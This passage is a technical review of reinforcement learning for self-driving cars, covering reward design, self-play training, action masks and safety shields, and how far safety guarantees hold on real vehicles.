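Each PPO update averages over a *mini-batch* of steps. Larger mini-batches let more simulators collect experience in parallel, so training can use more data. But when the researchers raised the size from 256 to 1,024 steps, the driving score with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2.

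On many routes, the agent had learned not to drive. A stationary car is well positioned in its lane and faces the right way, so it earns two of the three kinds of reward. If it pulls away before it has learned to steer, it loses both. The researchers suspect that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise help the policy stop standing still. With Roach's reward, some agents also learned to wait at green lights, because standing still at the next red light earned the full speed reward.

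The simpler reward at each step is

r = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Progress is the percentage of the route that the agent completed in that step, so the whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p falls below 1 while the agent breaks a lesser rule, and T is 1 when a collision or a red-light violation ends the episode. An agent that runs a red light halfway along the route loses 1 point and the chance to earn the remaining 50. This penalty is much harsher than Gigaflow's, which is at most 1 point, but the agent can still choose to run the light.

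With this reward, a parked car earns nothing. The score was 21 with mini-batches of 256, worse than Roach's 34, but rose to 38 with mini-batches of 1,024. The researchers then increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch to 16,384, which took a week on eight GPUs. The score rose from 31 to 64 on Longest6 v2, a harder benchmark than the one Gigaflow used. Roach scored 22. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it receives information about the coming scenario that no real car would have.

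On nuPlan, CaRL trained for 500 million steps and scored 90.6 in reactive traffic, compared with 92.1 for the best rule-based planner in the study. Gigaflow scored 93.8, about three points higher than CaRL, after roughly 2,000 times as many steps. The comparison favours CaRL in one respect, because it trained on nuPlan and Gigaflow didn't.

### What a self-play policy learned about traffic rules in Tartu

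Sisask and colleagues tried a version of Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the policy. Each training world was a 200-metre square with 32 agents. They trained two kinds of network, each with about 600,000 parameters, for 8 to 10 days on one GPU. The simpler Deep Sets network trained on 630 years of driving, and the slower Transformer on 57.

The table shows the results on CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 routes, with infractions per kilometre.

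| Policy | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions | Red lights run | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 0.16 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Transformer | 29 | 84% | 0.02 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles no more often than Gigaflow did on these routes. Its score was low mainly because it ran red lights and stop signs, and partly because it didn't finish every route. The Deep Sets network had 11 times as much experience as the Transformer and scored about the same, so more experience alone didn't fix this. Gigaflow also had a network ten times as large and trained on variants of the CARLA maps, so the gap between its score and the Transformer's has several possible causes.

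Sisask and colleagues then built scenarios in Tartu to find out which rules the Transformer had learned. In 128 scenarios, the car had to turn at a junction but started in the wrong lane. It changed lanes in time in all but one, though often only one to three seconds before a left turn.

The policy did not learn what a stop line means. In 63 scenarios, a car on a side road with a stop line would collide with a car on the main road unless one gave way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scenario. Training had produced a different convention for who goes first, which works because all copies of the policy follow it, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to stop.

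The car also behaved inconsistently at crossings. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at the roadside. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and passed in front in 15%. The reward had no term for behaviour towards pedestrians.

### Whether a mask would have closed the red-light loophole

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. In about 16% of them, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane while the light was red. In the rest, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation.

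The reward encourages this detour. The penalty for driving against the lane direction is at most 0.025 points per 0.1-second step. If the simulator applies this penalty in the oncoming lane, a three-second detour loses at most 0.75 points, less than the maximum penalty of 1 point for crossing the line.

A mask built on the same line would remove every action that takes the car across it while the light is red. The researchers report that the car didn't do that in any of the 110 cases, so the mask would have prevented none of them. Training with the mask could even make the detour more common, because driving round the line would be the agent's only alternative to waiting. With a penalty, the agent can also cross the line.

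Designers have to change the definition of the violation, no matter how they enforce it. They could extend the line across the whole road, or forbid entering the junction from that direction while the light is red. A mask with this broader rule would prevent the detour, but it would need an exception for cars that can no longer stop in time. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would discourage the detour but not prevent it. They note that Gigaflow ran very few red lights even though, as far as they know, it models them in much the same way, but they do not explain the difference.

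### Thirty minutes of human driving

The Tartu cars yielded at stop lines by a convention that works among copies of the same agent but may fail among people. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for self-play, and counters it by rewarding similarity to a large model trained on human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how little human data is enough. Their method uses human data, so it no longer counts as learning from scratch in the sense used here.

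They first train a network, the *anchor*, to imitate a small sample of human driving. They then train a policy by self-play with a very simple reward of 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. An extra term penalizes the policy for differing from the anchor:

penalty = λ · Σ h(a) · ln(h(a)/p(a))

Here h(a) is the anchor's probability for action a, p(a) is the policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.8 and otherwise holds its speed. The sum is 0.83 if the policy brakes with probability 0.2, but 0.03 if it brakes with probability 0.7. The penalty discourages unusual driving without forbidding any action, and it requires no handwritten rules.

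The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 recorded scenes in which the other road users repeated their original movements. The policy trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. With 10 minutes of human data the rate was 1.4%, and with 30 minutes it was 0.7%. Thirty hours brought no further improvement. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

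Collisions also became less severe with human data. The share involving a change in speed of more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy drove less hastily, taking an average of 64 steps to finish instead of 38. However, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenes with 30 minutes of human data, up from 0.6% without any. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the policies trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

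Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, which took 15 hours on a single consumer GPU. The main results don't cover red lights or stop signs, so they don't show whether a policy can also learn these rules from half an hour of human driving. Sisask and colleagues suggest using human data for rules that are hard to define, since they haven't found a general way to tell whether a car gave way at a stop line.

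### Cheaper simulation and larger penalties in 2026

These low costs depend on a simulator that supplies the positions of all road users directly. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that learning from images takes far more computation, because every step requires a realistic image and a pass through a large vision network. They therefore train a policy by self-play without images and then connect it to an existing vision network. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also avoids direct reinforcement learning from pixels, using a form of DAgger in which a student drives and learns from a teacher's choices in the situations it encounters. Performance kept improving with more experience.

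TerraZero, built by Wu and colleagues at the company Applied Intuition, runs simulation without images even faster, at 2.8 million steps per second on eight GPUs. The TerraZero paper lists 530,000 steps per second for Gigaflow, but that matches Gigaflow's speed without the filter. Gigaflow reaches 1.2 million with the filter, which makes TerraZero about 2.3 times as fast, though the hardware may differ.

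Wu and colleagues argue that when experience is this easy to generate, saving computation matters more than saving steps. TerraZero draws stretches of driving for training with a probability that rises with their total absolute advantage, rather than dropping steps below a threshold. It draws a stretch with ten times the total about seven times as often. Their argument weakens the case for restricting actions in simulators, because the clearest benefit of restriction in the highway experiment was that training took fewer steps.

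TerraZero enforces traffic rules more strictly than Gigaflow, but still through penalties. The penalty is 3 + 0.1v for running a red light and 5 for violating a stop line, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. To clear a stop sign, the car has to stay below a set speed for a certain time. The simulator can also stop or remove an agent that breaks a rule. TerraZero also penalizes driving against traffic, and Wu and colleagues state that they never mask it.

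The policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, slightly above Gigaflow, but the policy had trained on nuPlan maps. The score doesn't account for red lights, so it gives no evidence of how well the larger penalties work. On InterPlan, a set of unusual scenes with roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers, the policy scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner. In a larger version of the test, its score for driving in the right direction was 88.8 out of 100, one of its lowest. Some InterPlan scenes require the car to overtake or pass a stopped vehicle, so driving in the wrong direction is not necessarily a mistake.

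### A million steps and a trillion steps

The systems in the table used very different amounts of experience. The step counts for Tartu are the years of driving divided by the step length of 0.1 seconds.

| Agent | Restricted | Steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| City junctions in Aachen | yes | 500,000 | about 24 hours, one processor thread |
| Highway with safety layer | yes | 1 million | 5.46 seconds per step |
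| CaRL in CARLA | no | 300 million | one week, eight GPUs |
| Tartu, Transformer | no | about 18 billion | 8–10 days, one GPU |
| Self-play with human data | no | 20 billion | 15 hours, one GPU |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | no | about 200 billion | 8–10 days, one GPU |
| Gigaflow | no | 1 trillion | under ten days, eight GPUs |

Gigaflow used a million times as many steps as the restricted highway agent, but the two learn different tasks, so the ratio doesn't show how much restriction reduces training. The highway agent only decides when to change lanes, and a conventional planner does the steering. Gigaflow's policy has to learn to steer as well, and it makes about seven decisions in the two seconds a lane change takes. It also has to handle junctions, roundabouts and traffic jams, in vehicles of many sizes and with many driving styles.

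The steps aren't equivalent either. Gigaflow's total counts the experience of all the agents in each world, and the filter discarded about 80% of it, leaving some 200 billion steps for the updates. The agents also reached different levels of skill. The highway agents stopped training when they reached between 75% and 88% of their goals, whereas much of Gigaflow's later training was on rare and difficult situations.

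Training steps with and without a safety layer can be compared fairly only on the same task. In the highway experiment, training took 3 million steps without the safety layer and 1 million with it. At Gigaflow's speed, simulating and learning from the 2 million steps saved would take less than two seconds.

None of these large systems has been compared with an otherwise identical version trained with a traffic-dependent rule check, so it is unknown whether restriction would reduce the experience they need. The more elaborate checks would be far too slow. The highway layer added 5.35 seconds per step, which over a trillion steps comes to about 170,000 years of computing. Even a check that took 16 milliseconds, like the one in the hard-shoulder example, would need about 500 years, or more than 18,000 processors running in parallel for ten days. Simple masks might be fast enough. Gigaflow already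 tests every step for collisions, leaving the road and crossing stop lines, and a mask that looks one step ahead could use the same calculations, though it would have to run them for all 12 actions instead of one.

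## Simulator, real vehicle, and rules added only after training

A slow rule check is a bigger problem in a simulator than on a real vehicle. Gigaflow simulates more than a million steps per second, so even a one-millisecond check would take up most of its training time. A real car that makes ten decisions per second has a tenth of a second between them, so a check that finishes within that time doesn't lengthen training.

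Crashes matter far more on a real vehicle than in a simulator. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained unrestricted agents for a million steps each in the MetaDrive driving simulator. Agents that used distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), an off-policy algorithm, averaged about 7,400 collisions, and PPO agents averaged about 45,000. At ten steps per second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving, so even the DSAC agents hit something about every 13 seconds. On a road, the first collision could injure someone and might well wreck the car before the agent had learned anything.

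### Learning with a person ready to take over

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to follow its lane on 250 metres of private road. They describe this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous vehicle. The policy received images from one camera and the car's speed and steering angle. It set the steering and a target speed, with no rule check on its choices. A safety driver took over when the car left its lane and couldn't recover, which ended the episode. The reward was forward speed, so the return depended on how far the car got before the driver stepped in.

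After each episode, the on-board computer took about 25 seconds to update the network while the driver steered the car back to the centre of the lane. The table shows the best result for each method.

| Policy | Training episodes | Distance in training | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
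| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

The compressed version used a second network to summarize each image in a short list of numbers. Its training episodes averaged 18 metres, and it drove less than one length of the road in total before it could complete the route alone.

The 15 minutes don't include the earlier work in a simulator, where the researchers chose the algorithm's settings. The task involved no traffic. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team stopped the episode and discarded it. Kendall and colleagues expect that as the policy improves, takeovers will become rare and the agent will get little feedback on its remaining mistakes.

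The 2025 study by Li and colleagues moved to campus roads at Tianjin University, shared with pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A human driver could take over at any time and keep driving. The program assigned a value of 1 to the driver's action and −1 to the agent's action that it replaced, and the agent learned from these values instead of a reward. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten per second, which is 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two hours.

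The driver took over often during the first 10,000 steps and less often after that. Takeovers rose again at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers added more complicated traffic. By 80,000 steps, the car could complete the route alone, and it later drove a second route that it hadn't trained on. The paper doesn't say how many test drives this involved.

A human supervisor greatly reduces the danger but doesn't guarantee safety. In MetaDrive, an agent trained with the same method had about 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps, or 0.64 per thousand, compared with 7.4 per thousand for unrestricted DSAC. A person driving without the agent had 23 collisions over the same number of steps, so the supervised agent did only slightly worse than the human. The method also takes a lot of human effort, since the supervisor drove for about 30% of the steps.

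### Learning under an automatic supervisor

*Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human supervisor with a shield. The vehicle was a one-tenth-scale race car that drove around a track at a constant 2 m/s. The policy received 20 laser distance readings and controlled only the steering.

Before training, a program computed the set of states from which the car can always stay on the track. It divided the map into squares of 2.5 centimetres, the car's direction into 41 angles and the steering range into nine values. It began with every state on the track and removed those from which all nine steering values led out of the set. It repeated this with the smaller set until no more states could be removed. During training, the shield only had to predict the next state and look it up. This works because nothing else on the track moves. With other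 cars, each state would also have to include their positions and speeds, and the set would quickly become too large to compute.

When the policy chose an unsafe action, a simple controller steered the car towards the centre line. Each intervention subtracted 1 point and ended the episode, and the agent received no other reward. Starting from a random network, the car learned to drive in two laps, or about 800 steps. This took ten minutes, including a stop every 20 steps to update the network, and the car never crashed. The researchers then removed the shield, and the car completed laps on this track and a second one.

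Evans and colleagues compared this car with one whose policy was trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. On the first track, the car trained under the shield took 32.5 seconds per lap and the other took 35.5. They conclude that training on the vehicle bypasses the gap between simulation and reality. However, the agent with the shield was also 1.7 seconds faster when they compared the two methods in simulation, so training on the vehicle can explain only about 1.3 of the 3 seconds. The agents also had different rewards, since the simulator-trained one earned points for progress along the track.

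The Tianjin group also replaced its human supervisor with a shield in a newer study, *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The policy first learned to imitate 24 human drives past obstacles. It then kept learning on a real ground vehicle while the shield, which combined a control barrier function with model predictive control, corrected unsafe actions. The vehicle practised passing obstacles with one side blocked and driving a figure of eight. The final test, a bend with two obstacles, was not part of its training.

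Training reduced the policy's reliance on the shield in two ways. When the shield changed an action, training moved the policy towards the corrected action. A second network predicted how often the shield would intervene later, and training favoured actions with fewer predicted interventions. The learned policies were tested without the shield to produce the results in the table, and each figure comes from 20 trials.

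| Method | One side blocked | Figure of eight | New bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| DSAC | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Shield's controller driving alone | 100% | 95% | 85% |

In separate tests on the blocked-side task, the shield corrected 4.3% of the imitation policy's actions, but only 0.7% after training with the full method. The improvement over imitation is large, but the full method's lead over the controller on the new bend comes from only two trials and could be luck.

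A good rule check is harder to build for racing at higher speeds. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), a survey of work with small race cars, reports that supervisors have made many physical tests possible, but that safe and unsafe actions are difficult to separate accurately in high-performance systems.

Training on the vehicle isn't always necessary either. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely in simulation, varying the simulated physics and modelling how the car's motors respond. Without further training, the policy then beat expert human drivers on a real small race car.

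### Training freely and adding the rules afterwards

If the agent trains in a simulator, engineers can leave its actions unrestricted there and add the rules only at deployment. In the highway experiment, agents trained without restrictions did well with a safety layer added after training.

In *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) tested adding rules only after training. Their deep Q-network chose manoeuvres in simulated two-way traffic with traffic lights. They trained the agent ten times for each training setup, with 250,000 steps per run, then applied the rules as action masks while testing it on 100 episodes. They argue that noisy observations can occasionally lead even a well-trained policy to choose a bad action, and that simple rules can catch the obvious cases.

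The first rule set prevented lane changes while the car was moving slowly in the lane on its route. The second also kept the car out of the oncoming lane and the cycle lane. The median success rate was 83.0% without a mask, 84.5% with the first rule set and 90.0% with the second. The agent normally waited a fixed number of steps after each decision. When the researchers shortened the wait after decisions to stay in the lane, the success rates with the two rule sets rose to 86.0% and 90.5%.

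The evidence for a trade-off between safety and speed is weak. Liu and colleagues see one because the stricter rules made the car about 3% slower than the first set, but with the shorter waits, the stricter rules made it about 3% faster. The stricter rules would also leave the car stuck behind a broken-down lorry on a two-lane road. The study didn't train an agent with the masks on, so it can't show whether it's better to apply them during training or only afterwards.

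In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) added a shield to a real car of the type Evans and colleagues used. They trained the policy in simulation without the shield, on four maps similar to the test area. The real car drove at up to 0.5 m/s. It hit an obstacle under the policy alone, but with the shield it went round the obstacle and reached the goal. This shows that the shield can run on a small on-board computer, but one example is little evidence of how reliable it is.

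The same researchers also tested an agent trained without restrictions in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Adding the shield reduced collisions from 10 to 0 and raised the number of goals reached from 1,907 to 1,925, whereas the highway safety layer lowered success by 8 to 10 percentage points. The shield probably avoided such a loss because projection changes each action as little as possible, and because it checks only the next 0.8 seconds, while the highway layer requires room for a whole manoeuvre followed by an emergency stop. The shield's guarantee therefore covers only those 0.8 seconds unless engineers add a fail-safe plan.

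### When the policy and the shield disagree

A policy trained without restrictions learns which actions work when the car carries them out. For example, it might learn to leave the highway by moving into a 15-metre gap just before the exit. If engineers then add a shield that requires 25 metres, the shield may reject every attempt until the car has missed the exit. The car should have changed lanes earlier, but the policy had no reason to learn this during training.

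The mismatch between policy and shield can also make the ride jerky. In *chattering*, the policy repeatedly moves towards a limit and the shield repeatedly corrects it. A car might alternately speed up and brake, for example, if its policy aims for a 20-metre gap but its shield requires 25 metres. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) demonstrated the problem on a small real drone. A PPO policy trained without a shield followed its course poorly when flown with one. A policy trained with the shield and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately.

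The size of the problem depends on how often the shield intervenes. Without the shield, the traffic agent of Kochdumper and colleagues crashed in only 0.5% of scenarios, so serious conflicts were probably rare. In another of their tests, the shield strongly influenced the path of a simulated drone flying through tunnels full of obstacles, intervening at 5,078 of 5,760 steps.

Training with the shield lets the policy adapt to it, but an overcautious shield may still limit what the policy can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a shield used during training doesn't lower final performance if it is permissive enough. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for competitive games between two robots and recommends using the same shield in training and deployment. Its proof assumes a perfect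 shield, which never changes a safe action. Checks that use set-based prediction don't meet this assumption because they also forbid some safe actions.

### What one trucking company discloses

PlusAI described its approach in a public statement in March 2026. Its planner learns from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and from simulated traffic produced by self-play. Engineers make conflicts more common in the simulation, for example by making 60% of the simulated drivers change lanes at the same time. On the road, a layer called Guardrails screens several trajectories proposed by the planner. This should reduce the mismatch, because if the first trajectory fails, the truck can use another one that the planner proposed.

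The statement mentions collision checks and "other fundamental constraints" but doesn't list them. It also doesn't say how Guardrails predicts other vehicles' movements, how often it rejects a trajectory, or what the truck does if every trajectory fails. It's also unclear whether Guardrails was active during training. The simulated drivers learn under "strict constraints" against intentional collisions and leaving the road, which could mean either penalties or forbidden actions.

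The company says the safety of its system is "moving beyond human capability", but gives no collision or intervention rates to support this. Other companies may combine learning and rules differently.

### Guarantees that lapse on the road

A hard guarantee depends on assumptions that are easy to satisfy in a simulator. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the whole state with limited error, and that the safety model covers all relevant behavior of the real system.

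The first assumption fails when the sensors miss an object. If they measure a gap as 30 metres with an error of at most 1 metre, the rule check can use 29 metres and the guarantee still holds. But if they don't detect a pedestrian, the check leaves that person out of its predictions and may approve a path through them. The fail-safe plan has the same flaw, because the check verified it against the same incomplete list of objects. Adding imaginary vehicles at the edge of the visible area helps with hidden traffic, but not with an object in plain view that the sensors miss.

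The second assumption fails when the model of the vehicle is wrong. Suppose the check uses a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², but a wet road allows only 5 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car then needs 40 metres to stop instead of 25. At the predicted stopping point, it is still moving at about 12 m/s.

Engineers can measure such errors and allow for them. Kochdumper and colleagues recorded how their race car moved and widened the model until it covered all the recordings. On those recordings, the acceleration differed from the model by at most 0.007 m/s². A full-sized car on ice, with worn tyres or a heavy load, would need much wider error limits, so the check would forbid more actions.

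Delays also matter more at higher speeds. The race car's shield took 0.14 seconds on average to correct an action, during which the car travelled at most 7 centimetres. A car at 30 m/s would travel 4.2 metres in that time. To keep the guarantee, the check has to start from every position the car could have reached by the time the calculation ends.

The 2026 study by Li and colleagues includes a formula for how model errors weaken a guarantee. Let h be the car's distance from an obstacle beyond the required minimum. The shield requires the predicted h at the next step to be at least ρ times its present value, where ρ is below 1. If the real h can fall short of this requirement by up to ε at each step, then after t steps

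h(t) ≥ ρᵗ·h(0) − ε·(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 2 centimetres, the last term approaches 20 centimetres, so the car might eventually come up to 20 centimetres closer than the required minimum. Engineers can compensate by adding 20 centimetres to that minimum. With an error of 20 centimetres per step, they would have to add 2 metres, and the car could no longer use many gaps. The bound applies only at the moments when the shield runs its check, and only if the shield always finds a solution.

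The shield's controller completed every test drive safely in simulation. With the real vehicle on the new bend, it completed only 17 of 20 safely, and it hit the second obstacle in at least one of the failures. Li and colleagues link that collision to the clearance the vehicle needed around the obstacle, but they don't identify which assumption failed.
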